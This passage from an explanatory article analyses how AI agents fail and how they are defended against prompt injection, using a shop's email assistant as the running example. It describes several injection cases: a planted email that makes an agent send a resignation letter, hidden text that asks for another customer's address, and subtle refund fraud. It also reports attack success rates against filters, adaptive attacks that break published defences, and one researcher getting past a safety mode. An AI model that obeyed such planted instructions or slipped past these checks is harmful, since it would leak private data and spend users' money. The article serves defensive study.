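At 99% per step, the chance of 50 correct steps is $0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$.

| Chance per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
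| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

This is a calculation from a simple model, not a measurement of real agents. It assumes that one wrong step ruins the whole task, whereas agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do harm, the chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. If it repairs 80% of its errors, its chance of finishing with none left uncorrected rises to about 90%. The share it repairs depends on the kind of error. Most agents in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues recovered from failed tool calls, but many of those calls returned an error message, which a search that returns the wrong Ms. Baker does not.

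The checks that Mandl and colleagues propose can divide a long task into stages, so that an error in one stage does not reach the next. Suppose a 50-step task has a checkpoint after every ten steps, and the agent can repeat a failed group of ten once. If the check never makes a mistake, the chance of success is

$$\Bigl(1-\bigl(1-0.99^{10}\bigr)^2\Bigr)^5\approx 0.955$$

This works only if the agent can undo the failed steps. For example, a checkpoint after a refund is too late because the agent has already sent the money.

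The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful, since one early misunderstanding can cause many later errors. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in ten and gets 10% of the steps in that task wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 90% of its 50-step tasks without an error, rather than the 61% predicted by the simple formula. The formula is too pessimistic here because the errors are concentrated in a few runs.

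Shared errors make it less useful to have several models check one another. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority's answer is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, it is wrong 10% of the time. Churilov's 104 invented package names are a real example. A programmer who asked a second model about one of those packages could easily get the same name.

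### Errors that spread between agents

Suppose the shop adds two more agents, one for stock and one for advertising. The email assistant wrongly records that a customer has returned 30 mugs. The stock agent adds 30 mugs to the inventory, and the advertising agent starts a sale to clear them, so the shop sells mugs it doesn't have. The stock and advertising agents both work correctly from the information they received, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem.

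According to Vinay, models often state false information as confidently as true information, so the people and programs that should check a result may accept a false one. Vinay also writes that agents can lose part of their shared memory during a task and continue with different versions of the facts. The first sign may be that the agents complete fewer tasks or repeat work, with no error message.

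There is little evidence on how often errors spread between deployed agents. Vinay's account is a classification based on earlier studies, and OWASP's agentic list included no real incident for cascading failures. The spread of react-codeshift is a documented case of a similar process, but people did much of the copying.

### Loops and their cost

An agent can also fail by never finishing its task. Vinay describes agents that repeat the same step indefinitely because they receive no signal that they have stopped making progress. The run may end only when it reaches a time limit.

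Loops can become expensive quickly because many agents send the whole conversation to the model again at each step. If every step adds $a$ tokens, the model processes a total of

$$a+2a+\dots+na = a\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

input tokens over $n$ steps. With 1,000 new tokens per step, 20 steps require 210,000 tokens and 200 steps require 20.1 million. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the cost rises from 63 cents to about $60. A run that is ten times as long therefore costs almost a hundred times as much. Discounts for repeated text can reduce the bill, and so can software that shortens the history.

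Two automatic systems can also keep replying to each other. If the shop's assistant answers an automatic "out of office" message, and the other mail system replies to every email, the exchange may continue until someone stops it. At one email a minute, the assistant would handle 2,880 emails in a weekend. At one cent to one dollar per run, this would cost about $29 to $2,880, and every run might look like a normal reply.

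These costs are calculated, not taken from losses reported by a company. An attacker could also tie up agents by luring them to a page that never finishes loading, as one site in Google's study tried to do.

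## Defences and what each leaves open

A shop can protect its assistant by making harmful actions less likely or by limiting the damage they do. Suppose a thief's email has a 1% chance of getting the assistant to refund $540. A more resistant model might cut that chance to 0.1%. A $20 cap on refunds would leave the chance at 1% but limit the loss to $20. The cap also limits losses from ordinary mistakes, such as a refund to the wrong Ms. Baker, which a model can make however well it resists attackers. Deterministic inference neither makes harmful actions less likely nor limits their damage.

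### Training models against attacks

To teach a model to rank instructions by their source, a developer gives it a simulated task, such as summarizing a page, and plants a conflicting instruction in the page. Rewarding the model for ignoring the planted instruction makes it more likely to ignore such instructions in future. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 this way on simulated web content.

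A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. OpenAI therefore uses automated red-teaming, in which one model keeps looking for new attacks on another. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this works for Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again. In one case it wrote an email telling the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

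OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a more powerful attacker, trained alongside the models it attacked. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defending models earned one for resisting and completing their original task. Without the requirement to complete the task, a model could score perfectly by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write injections to train GPT-5.6.

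GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests.

The 0.05% figure comes from tests with the same attacker that OpenAI used in training, but a shop faces other attackers. In Anthropic's tests, Gray Swan's indirect attacks succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that further training has uncovered new attacks that break existing models.

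### Filters on incoming text and outgoing actions

A filter, or detector, is a separate program that inspects a model's input or output. In many of its products, Anthropic runs filters it calls probes, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. In the shop, a probe might flag the hidden paragraph that asks for a former partner's address, and the classifier might block the search for another customer's order.

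Filters with the same purpose can differ greatly in quality, so a customer who knows only that a product has a filter knows little about how well the filter works. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without filters, 7.6% with the company's older filters and 1.4% with improved ones.

Filters also raise false alarms. Suppose again that one in 10,000 of the shop's 146,000 emails a year contains an attack. If a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest emails, it will flag about 13 attacks and 1,460 honest emails a year. An employee who checks the flagged emails will find about one attack in every 112. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but delay more emails from honest customers.

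For Opus 5 with thinking, probes reduced the success rate of programming attacks from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 of 40 to 4. The table shows the success rates with probes and their ratio to the rates without probes.

| Model, with thinking | Programming: attempts that succeeded | Share of the rate without probes | Computer use: attempts that succeeded | Share of the rate without probes |
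|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.18% | 32% | 0.25% | 46% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.09% | 30% | 5.11% | 72% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 29% | 1.46% | 65% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.41% | 91% | 0.46% | 56% |

Probes were generally less effective in computer use. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of the 14 scenarios, with or without probes. With thinking and probes on, about seven attempts succeeded, all in that scenario, or about 3.5% of the attempts made there. At that rate, an attacker has about a 30% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. With thinking off, the success rate across all scenarios was 0.39% without probes and 0.43% with them. Anthropic attributes this difference of one successful attempt to chance.

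Repeated attempts also helped attackers against an earlier model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the model in computer use succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

### Published defenses against adaptive attackers

The best evidence against relying on training and filters alone is *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 published defences. Some added warnings or reminders to the model's context. Others trained the model on known attacks, filtered its input or output, or gave it a hidden test that an attacker supposedly couldn't anticipate. For most of the defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero, but they were measured on fixed sets of attacks. When the researchers adapted their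 attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Two defenses that added wording to the context let through about 1% of fixed attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. The most resistant of the four filters let 71% of attacks succeed, and combining several filters did not solve the problem. Together, the more than 500 participants in an accompanying competition broke every scenario in a selected group, while an automated attacker broke 69% of them.

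These rates are not forecasts for the shop, because the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power and gave one of their automated attackers the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email would not see. They still consider filters worth using, because filters are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

The study is weaker evidence against training with GPT-Red, because its trained models had learned from attacks prepared beforehand. The researchers note that in image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it kept developing new attacks during training, as OpenAI's now does. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attacks it had explored.

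### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

With auto mode on, professional testers made ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios and never hijacked Opus 5. By the rule of three, the share of such scenarios that an attacker could break within ten attempts may still be as high as

$$\frac{3}{129}\approx 2.3\%$$

Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a limit of 0.23% per attempt. This is too optimistic, because attempts at the same scenario may not be independent.

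Even the 2.3% figure depends on doubtful assumptions. The rule requires a random sample of the situations the agent will face, but Anthropic selected these scenarios itself. The attacks would also have to resemble those of future attackers, who can study auto mode and revise their attempts. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but does not say whether the testers could rewrite their attacks after auto mode blocked them. If they could not, the result has the same weakness as the fixed tests in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

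With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 without thinking also had no successful attacks against it across 129 environments when Anthropic released it in May, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The document for Opus 5, published in July, reports that the same model without thinking failed in one scenario out of 129. The attacks or safeguards may have changed between the two tests, but even if they didn't, a model with no failures in a first test of this size could have a few in a later one.

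Opus 5 had no failures with auto mode, but it had failed in only 11 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards, so the results for other models are better evidence that auto mode stops attacks. Testers broke Mythos 5 in 71 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

### When error rates can be multiplied

If a probe misses 10% of attacks and an action classifier also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct formula is

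$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{probe misses}) \times P(\text{classifier misses} \mid \text{probe misses})$$

The last term is the chance that the classifier misses an attack that the probe has already missed. It equals 10% only if the two kinds of miss are independent. Anthropic describes its layers as failing independently because one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. An attack must defeat both layers, but placing them at different points does not make their misses statistically independent.

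Suppose one attack in ten is subtle, and each layer misses 90% of the subtle attacks but only about 1.1% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, the share of attacks that get past both is

$$0.1\times 0.9^2 + 0.9\times 0.011^2 \approx 8.1\%$$

This is eight times the figure from simple multiplication. An attacker who learns to write only subtle attacks gets past both layers 81% of the time. In the shop, a subtle attack could be a polite complaint that leads to an $18 refund. The email looks ordinary and the assistant issues such refunds every day, so both layers would miss the attack for the same reason.

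Multiplication gives a misleading estimate for Mythos 5 in programming. Probes left about 30% of the successful attacks on the other three models, which would predict a fall in Mythos 5's rate from 0.45% to 0.14%, but the measured rate was 0.41%. Both Mythos 5 rates come from only about 35 successful attempts in a few scenarios, so chance may explain part of the difference. The attacks that work on Mythos 5 may also be mostly ones that the probes miss.

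Multiplying the layers' miss rates is valid when one layer's decision doesn't depend on the attack. Suppose the shop's software picks half of all refunds at random, and an employee thoroughly investigates each refund picked. An attacker can reword an email to fool a filter, but the wording doesn't affect which refunds are picked. If the filters miss 10% of attacks, half of those, or 5% of all attacks, will also escape the employee's review.

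### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its current task requires. For the shop's assistant, this could mean a key that covers only retail orders, a lookup tool that returns only the sender's orders, and a limit on refunds. The shop's software has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow a limit in its instructions.

For programming agents, the usual defence is a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't contain the user's passwords or personal files and has restricted internet access. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with the security researcher Johann Rehberger that this is the only safe way to run an agent that attackers may target. Rehberger had reported getting past auto mode in Claude Code in about 80% of attempts, and in a few runs auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful program.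 Willison later accepted a reader's point that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. A sandbox limits the damage whether or not the model follows such an instruction.

To prevent data theft, a developer can remove one of Willison's three conditions. Each option has a cost for the shop.

| Condition to remove | Change to the assistant | Cost |
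|---|---|---|
| Private data | It cannot look up names, addresses or purchases | It can answer only general questions |
| Untrusted content | It reads only notes from the shop's staff | It can no longer read customers' emails |
| A way to send data out | It writes drafts, and employees send them | Employees must read up to 400 drafts a day |

A partial restriction may be enough. If the lookup tool returns only orders placed from the sender's email address, a hijacked assistant cannot give the man his former partner's address. Customers who write from a new email address would have to wait for an employee. OpenAI similarly lets Atlas users run the agent without signing in to their accounts. It also advises them to give specific instructions, because hidden text can more easily influence an agent that has been asked to handle all their email.

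Least privilege still allows harm within the limits it sets. If the shop caps each refund at $20 but sets no daily limit, a thief who obtains 50 refunds gets $1,000. A daily limit of $200 would stop the thief after ten refunds, but it would also delay refunds to honest customers after a bad delivery of mugs. The developer may also overlook a permission, as in EchoLeak, where an image could be used to send data out.

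### Checks by ordinary code and by employees

Developers can also use the property checks from testing to block harmful actions in deployment, if ordinary code applies them before each tool call runs. The checks apply whether the request came from an attack, a misunderstanding or random variation in the model's output. For example, a rule that refunds can go only to the order's owner would stop many thefts, as well as a mistaken refund to the wrong Ms. Baker.

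Such checks work best on precise values like amounts and order numbers. Free text is much harder to check. The code could search each reply for other customers' addresses, but an attacker could use the hidden paragraph to make the assistant spell out the numbers or describe the house by its nearest landmarks. Code also cannot establish whether a mug arrived broken.

An employee can judge a claim that code cannot check, for example by asking for a photograph. But reviewing every action takes time, and people who approve many harmless requests in a row stop reading them carefully. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn of this "confirmation fatigue" in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* and add that attackers can also deceive the reviewer.

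Suppose the assistant requests 100 refunds a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. An employee who spends 30 seconds checking each request will spend 50 minutes a day on them. The employee will see a wrong refund about once every ten days, after more than eight hours of checking, and might not notice it. If the shop requires approval only for refunds above $20, and there are ten of those a day, checking takes five minutes a day and the employee has more reason to pay attention. A thief can then keep each refund below $20, so the shop still needs a limit on the daily total.

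An employee can't judge a refund from an approval screen that shows only "Refund $54 for order 4127?" The screen would also have to show the email as the model received it, including any white text, and the name of the customer who placed the order.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

An assistant normally reads the email and then chooses its next action, so a stranger's text can affect the choice. In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between a privileged model that can request tool calls but never reads untrusted text and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. In the shop, the quarantined model might extract an order number from an email, and the software would store the number under a name such as ORDER. The privileged model could then request a lookup of ORDER without seeing the email or the number.

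This stops the email from adding a step, but an attacker can still change the data that a correct step uses. If a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, a line planted in the email could make the quarantined model extract the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses both problems. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program, based only on the user's request. The software that runs this program labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks these labels against a policy and allows or blocks the call.

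Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues describe, uses similar labels but lets the main model choose its steps one at a time. It hides a tool result from that model only when reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. If the main model needs information from the hidden text, a quarantined model fills in a fixed form, and the software accepts only answers that fit it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defenses, but not CaMeL or FIDES. Both enforce a policy in software, so unlike those 12 defenses, they do not have to recognize an attack. If the policy forbids emailing a customer's address to a stranger, the software blocks the email even when hidden text has led the model to try to send it.

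### The shop's assistant under FIDES

Suppose the shop rebuilds its assistant with FIDES, and the man sends his email about a late parcel, including the hidden paragraph about his former partner. The software labels the email untrusted and stores it under the name EMAIL. The main model receives this name and the shop's standing instruction to answer questions about orders.

The main model has the quarantined model fill in a form with two fields, the order number and the reason for writing, which can be "late", "broken", "wrong item" or "other". The hidden paragraph contains a request to search by surname, but the form has no field for that. At worst, the paragraph can change an answer, for example by substituting the woman's order number if the man knows it.

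The software then looks up the order and labels the result as readable only by the shop and the customer who placed the order. When the main model requests a reply to the man, the policy check tests whether he is a permitted reader. The software sends the reply with the tracking update if the order is his and blocks it if the order is hers.

Refunds are harder because the strictest policy lets no action with consequences depend on untrusted data. The assistant could never refund a broken mug, since the only evidence of the damage is the customer's email. The shop would have to make an exception, perhaps by accepting "broken" as a sufficient reason for a refund of up to $20 if the order belongs to the sender and the amount comes from the database. FIDES supports such exceptions by recording the type of each answer. A choice among four reasons leaves far less room for an attacker's words than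 a free sentence does, but a customer can still falsely claim that a mug is broken, as he could to an employee.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the simulated tasks in AgentDojo. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection in the test. With the policy checks off, hiding text and filling in forms reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. If the shop's present assistant could finish 300 emails a day without help, a reduction of that size would leave employees about 19 more to handle.

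With policy enforcement on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. A basic agent puts untrusted text straight into its context, after which the policy forbids many of its actions. FIDES keeps the text out, so the policy allows it more actions. These figures do not measure everything lost by replacing an unprotected agent with FIDES and its checks. They also come from older models, and the better result with o1 suggests that newer models might reduce the loss.

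How much this design restricts an agent depends on the task. Sending a tracking update to everyone with a late parcel takes the same steps whatever the customers have written. An instruction to do whatever today's emails ask cannot work this way, because the emails determine the steps. The more a company wants its agent to choose its steps based on strangers' text, the less such a design can protect the company without interfering with the agent's work.

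### What the information-flow designs leave open

Labels can miss information that leaks through something the program did not do. Suppose a program writes "valuable" on a public record if an order exceeds $100. The software can label the record as containing private information when the program writes the word. Otherwise, no step touches the record and its label stays the same, but anyone who knows the rule can infer that the order was for $100 or less. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies leaks of this kind in CaMeL. Leaking a single yes-or-no answer rarely matters, and most such systems tolerate small leaks, but CaMeL also lacks a mathematical proof of which leaks it prevents. *The LLMbda Calculus* adds that these systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely. In the shop example, the exception would be the rule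 that accepts "broken" as a reason for a refund.

CaMeL also checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. If a plan has 30 steps and the last one breaks a rule, the first 29 may already have cost money or changed records. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built CaMeLoT, an extension that checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a map of every state the program could reach, and a standard verification program compares the map with rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A rule for the shop could be

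$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \text{order checked})$$

The letters AG mean that the statement must hold in every state on every possible path, so no path may reach a refund without a check of the order. A similar rule could require that every complaint eventually receives an answer, which is awkward to express as a check on single tool calls. If a plan breaks a rule, the verification program returns a path that breaks it, and the model uses that path to repair the plan.

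CaMeLoT simplifies loops by assuming that they may stop or continue after any round, so it can reject a safe plan. It also cannot check facts that appear only when the program runs, such as who placed an order, and leaves those to CaMeL. Like CaMeL, it trusts the user's request and the output of some tools. If the shop trusts its order database completely, a gift message from a stranger will carry a trusted label. A language model can help turn written rules into temporal logic, but it may produce a valid formula with the wrong meaning.

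None of these designs ensures that the quarantined model's answers are correct. If a recruiter's assistant used one of them, text hidden in a CV could not make it send out private data, but could still raise the applicant's score.

### The dispute over whether prompt injection can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This forecast assumes that attackers will keep adapting and that prompt injection resembles fraud against people, which has survived every countermeasure so far. OpenAI adds that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. The forecast is not a proof, but it carries some weight because OpenAI made it while promoting a browser agent. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that experts see the risk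 as "a feature not a bug".

Seven months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew a much more hopeful conclusion from Anthropic's results, in which no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder notes that this result holds only with auto mode on. Willison (2026) quotes a more modest claim from Anthropic's Boris Cherny, that Opus 5 is "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

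OpenAI's forecast could still be right despite the browser result. That result comes from one company's tests of its own product, and its upper limit of 2.3% of scenarios depends on future attacks resembling the testers' attacks. In Anthropic's own tests of programming and computer use, some attacks still succeeded with probes on, which is a reason not to extend the browser result to other agents. The improvement still matters if the forecast is right. A browser agent that attackers can hijack only with rare skill and many attempts is much safer than one that fails in most scenarios, even if nobody can prove that it will never fail.

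Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in general but says that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The first reader to comment disputes that prevention is impossible, objecting that the paper Schneier relies on concerns jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might separate instructions from data, even if present models always remain somewhat open to confusion. David C's argument has the same limit.

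CaMeL and FIDES can block a particular theft without making the model any harder to deceive. A shop using either could reasonably consider the theft of customers' addresses solved if its policy is correct and its software enforces that policy everywhere data can leave the system. False claims about broken mugs would remain a problem because the model could still believe them.
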